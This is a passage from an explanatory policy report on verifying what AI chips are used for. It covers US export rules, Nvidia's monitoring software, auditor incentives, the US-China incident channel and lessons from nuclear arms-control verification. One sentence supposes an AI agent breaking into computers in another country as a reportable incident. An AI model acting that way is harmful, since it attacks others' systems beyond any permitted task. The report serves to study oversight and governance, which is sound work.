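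That week the Chip Security Act also cleared its last committee obstacle when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it and two related bills in the final version of the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. In November, The Korea Times reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed any of the three bills (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

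The act would establish where a chip is, whereas Fleet Intelligence collects more information about the chip. Customers install the program on their servers, and it sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, including each GPU's utilization, power, temperature and faults (Nvidia, 2026). It also checks that the firmware is genuine. The company's training run left about 60% of the chips' capacity unexplained. Utilization readings could show whether the chips were idle, but not what a busy chip was training.

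The readings also come from a computer that the chips' owner controls. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the hardware's identity and configuration on Nvidia's two newest generations, but not on the older Hopper chips. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or how auditors will confirm locations.

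Rewards can persuade customers to accept workload checks when no law requires them to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described an earlier version of Nvidia's policy, under which cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. A chipmaker could offer the same reward to customers who accept workload checks, though it would have little reason to if its competitors sold chips without requiring checks.

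#### The H200 rule

The US government offered chip makers a trade of its own in January 2026. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had presumed it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its US sales. An independent laboratory in the US has to review every shipment, usually by testing samples, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users in China and seven other places.

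A few conditions cover how the chips are used. The exporter has to confirm that the chips aren't for military use. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter also has to verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The laboratory can't test either promise, because its work ends before the chips leave the United States. BIS says it will confirm exporters' statements by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require anyone to record workloads.

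Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Sale conditions give a government little influence once sales stop, so they are a weak basis for checks that have to last for years.

### Data-centre operators

An operator would have to admit inspectors, make room for network taps and keep records for months after a job ends. Faulty monitoring equipment could interrupt the operator's service, and customers who value secrecy might move to an operator without monitoring. An operator therefore has good reason to wait for a rule that binds its competitors too.

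The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a binding rule of this kind, written for a narrow purpose. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best US chips had been renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS expresses the limit in total processing performance, or TPP:

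TPP = R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit is 12 million across one data centre or several linked ones, so 758 H100s exceed it. If our company's 10,000 chips were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 13 times the limit.

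TPP measures what chips could do at full speed, so a Chinese customer that rents 758 H100s is over the limit even if it leaves them idle. A Chinese customer that runs 700 of them day and night is under the limit. At the rate used earlier, 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those 700 chips could perform up to 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

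#### What operators now have to know

The exporter can't simply avoid finding out who uses the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes two layers of screening, in which the data centre checks who owns its customers and the exporter obtains the results. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore be unable to buy chips. The MIRI-published design treats missing records similarly.

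Operators that never imported anything can also be liable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if installed chips start serving a restricted customer above the limit, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs permission. Operators already providing such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A legal guide for data centres on Mondaq puts civil penalties for export violations at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and says that an operator can be liable without intending to break the law.

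Two of the rule's conditions depend on what the chips run, and billing records can't show whether either applies. The licence requirement doesn't apply to a data centre that provides the computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The exporter claims this exemption by filing a report with BIS, and none of the three law firms' accounts mentions a technical check that the chips run only a recommender system. A licence is also needed, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), when a permitted customer uses the access to train or supply models for a restricted company.

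These conditions give operators a reason to adopt partial verification, because an operator that could prove what its chips ran would be better protected against prosecution. BIS could strengthen this incentive by approving licences faster for operators that keep committed logs. Some current rules instead encourage operators to stay just under a threshold. BIS applies an older control when a restricted company is the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that Nvidia advised neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%.

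The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. It may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to say its regulations didn't cover computing provided as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The House has passed that bill, but the Senate hasn't. Nvidia says it supports a law to give the new rules a firmer legal basis.

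Host countries can ask for more direct evidence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two would at least show whether a site was using far more electricity than its declared chips could draw.

### Developers

The developer would have to provide the model's weights, code and logs, and make its software repeatable enough for others to re-run samples. The re-runs would cost little compared with the original run. The company's 90-day run took 21.6 million chip-hours, so repeating 30 of its 720 stretches would take 900,000. If a chip-hour costs $2, that is $1.8 million, compared with about $43 million for the full run. A leak of the weights could cost far more, and customers or regulators could use the records to sue the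 developer.

US developers have accepted little of this so far. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

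The accord is one page long and has no legal force. It doesn't require the audits to be published or set out how to do them. A company could complete all four steps without showing anyone what its chips had been used for that month. Nvidia signed alongside its customers, and its sales records could help to check their chip counts, but nothing in the four layers provides for that comparison. The accord does note that it may eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

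Evaluators working inside AI companies would see more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September that companies take in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would confirm that staff follow safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

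Evaluators with that access could inspect the software that assigns jobs to chips and compare its records with the company's public statements. This may be the quickest way to begin checking workloads at a cooperative company. But evaluators could miss a secret job that isn't in those records unless they also had meters or network taps that the company couldn't alter. The commitment also doesn't oblige other companies to let evaluators in.

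### Agreements between competitors

A developer may be more willing to accept checks if its rivals do too, especially if it is slowing down and wants proof that they are as well. In the United States, an agreement to slow down together could be illegal, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts assess such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Other agreements are illegal "per se", regardless of their benefits, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors solely to restrict output.

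A court could classify a promise by AI companies to train fewer or smaller models as a restriction on output under antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument would then be unlikely to save the promise. The companies would be safer if they funded safety research together and each chose its own pace. A US law on cooperative research partially protects such joint projects. Embedded evaluators avoid the antitrust problem because each company can invite them independently.

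Shared verification falls between these cases. Four developers could agree on a format for declarations without limiting what any of them trains. But if each developer could see through the system when its rivals' training runs would finish, they could all slow down without discussing it. The developers could reduce this risk, and protect their secrets, by sending their records to an independent body that released only a verdict.

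Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or exemptions from antitrust law. Informal approval isn't enough, because the Supreme Court said in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave oil companies no immunity. Trump's signature on the accord is therefore unlikely to protect companies that use their meetings to agree on limits. Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement, or a regulator with authority from Congress could set the limit itself. If a regulator set the limit, each developer would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals, and the regulator could demand evidence from companies that would never have joined voluntarily. A US exemption wouldn't protect companies under Europe's own competition law.

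### Auditors

An auditor would need secure equipment, staff who understand AI clusters, and a willingness to report bad news to whoever is paying. It could face lawsuits if it missed a violation, and a leak could ruin it. The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. It also doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

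#### Who pays

The H200 rule is stricter, although its laboratories do a much simpler job. A laboratory can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the sale, and can earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. The laboratory, not the exporter, chooses which chips to test. But the exporter still picks the laboratory, so one that fails too many shipments may get less work.

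Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a developer and would lose them by reporting a violation. Staying quiet is against its interests only if

p × L > V

where p is the chance that somebody later exposes the cover-up, L is what the auditor would then lose and V is the value of the fees. If p is 10%, the loss would have to exceed $200 million. A small audit firm may not be worth that much, and it can't lose more than it has. Larger fines would therefore do little. It would be more effective to make exposure likelier, or to make sure that an honest report doesn't cost the auditor its income.

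A regulator could collect a fee from all developers and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still pay, but none could punish its auditor by hiring another. The regulator could also guarantee each auditor a fixed term and require a developer that wanted to end it early to explain why. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company should pay, which is aimed at the same problem.

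#### Who approves and checks the auditors

BIS sets the qualifications for laboratories under the H200 rule and can withdraw its approval "at any time and for any reason". An exporter using that laboratory then loses the easier review until it finds another. That power lets BIS act quickly against a careless laboratory, but a government could also use it to threaten an auditor whose honest findings embarrassed it. For workload audits, it would be better if the government had to publish its reason and the auditor could appeal.

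Approval by one government won't satisfy a rival. The rule requires laboratories to be headquartered in the United States and free of Chinese control. That is reasonable for a US export check, but China would have little reason to regard such a laboratory as neutral. Under a mutual agreement, each side would need auditors it trusted, or the two governments would have to jointly approve the auditors.

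Somebody also has to test the auditors' work. A second team could repeat a random sample of audits without seeing the first team's conclusions. The regulator could also have a few developers secretly insert false records, then count how many the auditors found. If an auditor missed 5 out of 20, the regulator would have a measure of performance that it couldn't learn from the audit reports. In accounting, a permanent board does similar work. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit US public companies.

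#### Keeping access

Embedded evaluators depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large US banks, but a developer that invited evaluators voluntarily may be able to remove them if it dislikes their findings, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The developer could also let them stay but stop inviting them to important meetings, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

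Regulators can make this more difficult without running the evaluations themselves. A law could give evaluators a right to particular records and require them to report any refusal. Evaluators could also serve for limited periods and wait before taking a job at a company they had examined. Replacing everyone at once would waste what they had learned about the company's systems, so replacing a few each year would make more sense.

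Reporting lines inside a company can also change quickly. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* reports that Nvidia first said the officer would answer to a board committee, then said a week later that the officer would report to Huang and the board. The officer may still do a good job, but will now report partly to an executive whose decisions need checking.

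### Governments

Only governments can make the other parties take part. They would have to pass the necessary laws, pay for inspectors and share some of what customs and intelligence agencies know. In an agreement with a rival, they would also have to admit foreign inspectors or equipment to domestic sites, which could reveal military work or weaken their own companies.

The Megaspeed case shows how a government can investigate without a workload monitor, and how long that can take. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. US agents checked sites with Singapore's police, and the Justice Department later took over the case, which was still open in November 2026. Singapore and Malaysia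 were each investigating whether chips had left Malaysia for another country.

The US agents needed Singapore's cooperation to visit the sites. A government may also hold back because enforcement would interfere with another policy. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. The Treasury, which had criticised the delay, and the National Security Council then directed the writing of the remote-access rule. If a similar dispute arose over an AI violation, officials might be tempted to ignore good evidence. Legal deadlines for investigating alarms would make that harder.

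The US government is still deciding its broader AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, until around the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need mutual verification, have only started to discuss AI accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an earlier meeting, held in Switzerland in 2024, at which the US delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated this as a theoretical worry and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal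 for limits as a trap. Later in 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not given a start date for the channel, defined the incidents it would cover or said what information each side would share.

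By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue was established and that the governments were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in control. He did not mention inspections or limits on computing.

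The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on each government learning about incidents at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country might qualify. Chris McGuire, another expert in the report, thought the September summit had probably achieved about as much as relations currently allow.

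Even a working channel between the governments wouldn't verify what chips ran, because each side would be reporting on itself. But if one side reported an accident, the other might want to know which model was involved and whether its owner had really stopped it. Checking committed logs could settle both questions while exposing less than an open-ended inspection would, and after an accident both governments might want the answers.

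Export controls make broader cooperation harder. A chip register would help verify an AI agreement, but China has mostly seen chip tracking used to keep chips away from it. An honest Chinese declaration might also have to include smuggled chips. If the US used the declaration to prosecute the suppliers, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to leave those chips out. The two governments would have to decide beforehand whether the US could do this, and a US promise not to would be unpopular in Congress.

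### Joint staff or direct inspection

If the two governments agreed to verify workloads, they could inspect each other directly or set up a technical secretariat, a permanent office run jointly by both. Under direct inspection, each government would send its own experts and equipment to the other's data centres. Neither would have to rely on an international employee who might secretly work for the other side. But each would be letting its main rival's specialists into sensitive buildings, and any inspector's mistake could quickly become a diplomatic dispute.

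A secretariat could keep the chip register, choose samples and maintain the test suite. Its staff would get to know the sites over many years, and they could give both governments the same verdict without passing on the underlying records. But it would hold valuable information in one place, making it a target for spies. The governments would also have to agree on its staff, its budget and what it could do if one of them objected. If each government had a veto, the one under suspicion could block an investigation.

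The number of countries affects the choice. If n countries all inspect each other, they need

n × (n − 1)

separate inspection arrangements, because each country inspects every other one. A secretariat needs only n. For two countries both numbers are two, so a secretariat doesn't save any visits. For ten countries, direct inspection takes 90 arrangements and a secretariat takes ten. Smaller countries may also lack the specialists to inspect an AI cluster, and would otherwise have to accept the word of the United States or China.

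The two governments could share a secretariat to maintain the register, the timetable and the public test cases, while each kept its own checking computers and its right to examine the other's sites. If both governments trusted it enough, the secretariat could supply the third-party computer in the MIRI-published design. It could begin with a small technical staff for the incident channel. Triolo expects the channel to need one, and suggests that it could work through existing AI safety institutes.

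## What does arms control show about building verification jointly?

Rival governments have built verification systems together, mostly to check each other's nuclear weapons. Some of that work took decades, and some never led to an agreement. Several treaties began with weak checks, so their history shows what incomplete verification can miss.

Baker, who later led the RAND survey of AI verification, reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023): agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements to limit US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failure, while some weaker early versions missed serious violations. The public record would not include violations that stayed secret.

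### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958, experts from the Soviet Union and the West met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part, because seismometers pick up earthquakes as well as explosions and the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that about 650 were needed. After seven weeks the delegates settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170.

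That consensus soon collapsed. The United States exploded more bombs underground in October 1958 and concluded from the results that the agreed network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the Americans had used different seismometers from the agreed type. Then an American physicist calculated that a country could make an explosion's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by setting the bomb off in a large underground cavity. The Soviet side was outraged that a government supposedly seeking a treaty was studying how to evade it. Teams that test AI monitoring equipment also have to invent ways to cheat, so two governments would be wise to agree beforehand that this is part of the work.

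Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but the two sides couldn't agree on how many visits to allow. In letters after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year in the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives the two positions in early 1963 as seven and three visits. Richards and Zavales give seven and three as the numbers of automatic seismic stations under discussion, so accounts differ. Daley's main point holds with either set of figures. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, rather than on seismology.

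The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side monitored the other with its own instruments. Radioactive fallout dropped greatly. But over the next three decades, states conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, and the superpowers kept developing new weapons.

The official advice had been far too pessimistic. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Part of the error came from the formula for converting a tremor's magnitude, m, into the explosion's yield in kilotons, Y:

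m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y

According to this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. But at the main Soviet test site, the relationship turned out to be

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

so the same magnitude meant only 2.5 kilotons. Because of differences in the rock, a Soviet explosion was much easier to detect than an equally large one in Nevada.

Seismologists also found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. When the two send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests to the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

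A complete test ban in 1963 might not have worked as well, because the largest improvements came from monitoring real underground tests, which a ban would have stopped. But Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network would have been about ten times more sensitive than the United States required.

### Twenty years of shared seismology

The next joint effort had much more time. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly monitor a complete test ban, although no such treaty was close. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that over 50 countries took part during the next two decades. Every report, data format and procedure needed unanimous agreement.

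The group tested its procedures in three increasingly realistic trials. In 1984 the participants exchanged basic measurements by telex. In a six-week trial in 1992 they also exchanged parts of the original recordings. Centres in Australia, Russia, Sweden and the United States each processed them. Reconciling the four sets of results was so difficult that the group concluded a single centre would be better. If an AI agreement relied on several independent checking computers, as Cankaya proposes, its parties would need to plan for similar disagreements.

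The third trial ran continuously from January 1995 to February 2000 and catalogued 99,212 events, most of them earthquakes. Software made a first list of events. Analysts then rejected about half of them and added others that the software had missed, which made up about a tenth of the final list. In one experiment, two teams analysed the same data separately, and their lists differed mainly over the weakest signals. The participants therefore knew how often their system made mistakes, and which kinds, before any treaty depended on it.

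The verification system in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came largely from the group's work, and the treaty's data centre in Vienna took over from the trial in 2000. The centre publishes measurements but leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty still isn't in force because several countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway, and Baker notes that it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

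The scientists still depended on politics, because some states had long objected to sharing continuous recordings as they came in, and only the rapid political changes of the early 1990s removed that obstacle. The group also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. Seismologists wanted the recordings for their own research, and earthquake records reveal few secrets. A developer's training logs would also be useful to other researchers, but mainly to the developer's competitors.

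### Sixteen years to agree on a measurement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could check the other with seismometers outside its territory, but these measurements had an uncertainty factor of about 1.5. A 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 100 to 225 kilotons, so a permitted test near the limit could look like a violation. Studying the rock at the test site would reduce the factor to about 1.3, or a range of 115 to 195 kilotons.

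The Reagan administration considered this too inaccurate and wanted to use CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. To accept CORRTEX, the Soviet Union would have to admit American specialists and equipment to its nuclear test site.

The two governments settled the matter with an experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They agreed that each country would explode one bomb while both sides measured it on site. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The United States hoped to give the Soviet Union enough information to accept routine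 use of CORRTEX, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

The experiment also made it possible to check the older seismic method against on-site measurements. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. The two governments then agreed on a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Baker knows of no clear case in which a state broke any of the test bans, so the weak checks mainly caused delay and suspicion.

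Leaders of the Soviet team later said the most important result was getting to know the American scientists. They may be right, but the visits were possible only because relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. In a modest AI version, each country could run one declared job in its own data centre while both sides measured it.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear warheads and confidential AI models pose the same problem for inspectors, who have to confirm something about an object that its owner can't reveal. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to place material from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring without exposing the weapons' design.

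Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recalls that the participants first looked for an instrument that couldn't pick up secret information. He ran the IAEA's office for the project. When they found no suitable instrument, they turned to an information barrier, a sealed system that makes a detailed measurement but releases only a pass or a fail. It asked three questions about each container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
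2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The prototype was a large box with a green light for yes and a red light for no, and it switched itself off if anyone opened it. The participants didn't try to prove that the object had come from a warhead, because that would have required more sensitive information.

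By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement and had largely settled how to begin at one storage site in each country. But the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. In Shea's words, they decided to "call it a success, and walk away", and the project ended in 2002.

The project's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) is more cautious, because the parties had not finished working out how they could all trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied a device, American or Russian specialists would examine it using secret methods, and might then reject it without explanation or never return it. The three parties decided to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they finished.

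American and Russian laboratories continued the work and demonstrated the prototype in 2009. The demonstration satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the prototype before using it. The project is good evidence that rivals can build a simple measuring device together, but it doesn't show that they could jointly build a processor able to re-run an AI model.

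Britain and Norway began similar research in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain couldn't legally share design information with it. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the owners of a mock weapon, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and British specialists played the inspectors. The two countries also built an information barrier together and were still reporting on the research in 2015. The research never led to a working inspection system, because no agreement required anyone to dismantle warheads under international inspection. Britain and Norway were also allies, so their success is weaker evidence that rivals could work together this way.

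### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. But it provides for no routine inspections and no organisation to carry them out. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, yet it secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

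Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose companies' trade secrets, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying precedent for AI because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, just as the same chips can run an approved model or train a forbidden one. An insider revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme about 14 years after the treaty took effect.

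### From satellites to factory gates

Checks on nuclear missiles did become stronger. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and missile defences. Both countries relied on satellites and other ways of watching from outside, because the Soviet government regarded inspections as espionage. Satellites could show how many missile silos there were, but not how many warheads were inside a missile. Each side later accused the other of violating agreements that had limited checks, but Baker considers these cases too ambiguous to show how well the monitoring worked.

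The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors visited to count and measure them. Inspectors also stayed permanently outside one missile plant in each country to check what left through the gate, although they couldn't go inside. START I, signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range missiles. During some inspections, soft covers hid the shape of the warheads but let inspectors count them.

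Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each country used satellites and spies to look for hidden ones. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that US monitoring had been adequate, mainly because of US intelligence sources. Detecting the violation didn't save the treaty, though, and the United States left it in 2019.

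New START, the successor to START I, dropped the earlier treaty's permanent monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Negotiators knew this only from the experience of START I.

Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones. He therefore recommends starting AI verification with a limited system whose legal powers and methods can expand quickly. But a weak system can also stay weak, as the biological weapons treaty has for 50 years. The INF inspections became possible when Gorbachev accepted a level of intrusion that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

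### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. Since the early 1970s they have had to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations with measurements, samples and cameras. A state could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors therefore make quick measurements of many containers to detect large removals, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small ones. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion large enough to make one bomb.

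Iraq got around these checks by building secret facilities. It came close to making a nuclear weapon, and inspectors learned the scale of its programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators who designed the system had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants and that few countries could build everything they needed. The original checks also missed secret facilities that Iran, Libya and Syria built.

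Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. The checks may have deterred cheating at declared sites, but the states that wanted weapons pursued them elsewhere. Re-executing a company's declared jobs would likewise not detect work in hidden data centres.

In response to Iraq, governments agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can also request access to suspicious places elsewhere in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and soil. Samples from three undeclared sites in Iran contained traces of processed uranium.

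The new system still has gaps. States can refuse the protocol, and the IAEA depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements had undeclared nuclear activities. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build a secret plant for producing bomb material while under the protocol, so he considers this part of the system nearly untested.

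Better detection doesn't guarantee an effective response. Inspectors discovered in the early 1990s that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy failed to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter checks?

Wan, Miars and colleagues compared the verification rules in 31 arms control agreements at a two-day event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six factors, including how many kinds of checks it has, how much access inspectors get and whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection.

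| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
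| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.82 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave the most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. Other weights would change the scores, and the project's online tool lets users try them.

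The scores rate the treaties' rules, not how well those rules work. The biological weapons and Antarctic treaties score less than two points apart, but only the first had a member that hid a huge weapons programme. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the US–Soviet treaties to political symmetry, meaning that both countries wanted strict checks and could demand them. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't prove it. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to models and training data.

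### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips and uranium both have civilian and military uses, and companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. Baker therefore counts dual use and corporate involvement as similarities between the AI and nuclear fields. But a chip, unlike uranium, can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds without leaving a physical trace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Inspectors have no similar way to measure whether a trained model is dangerous.

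Private ownership also matters more for AI than it did for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could order their armed forces to open missile bases to inspectors. Much of the most advanced AI runs in commercial data centres, which could lose customers over inspections. Nuclear-armed states faced a milder version of this problem. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states offered to accept IAEA checks on their own commercial plants.

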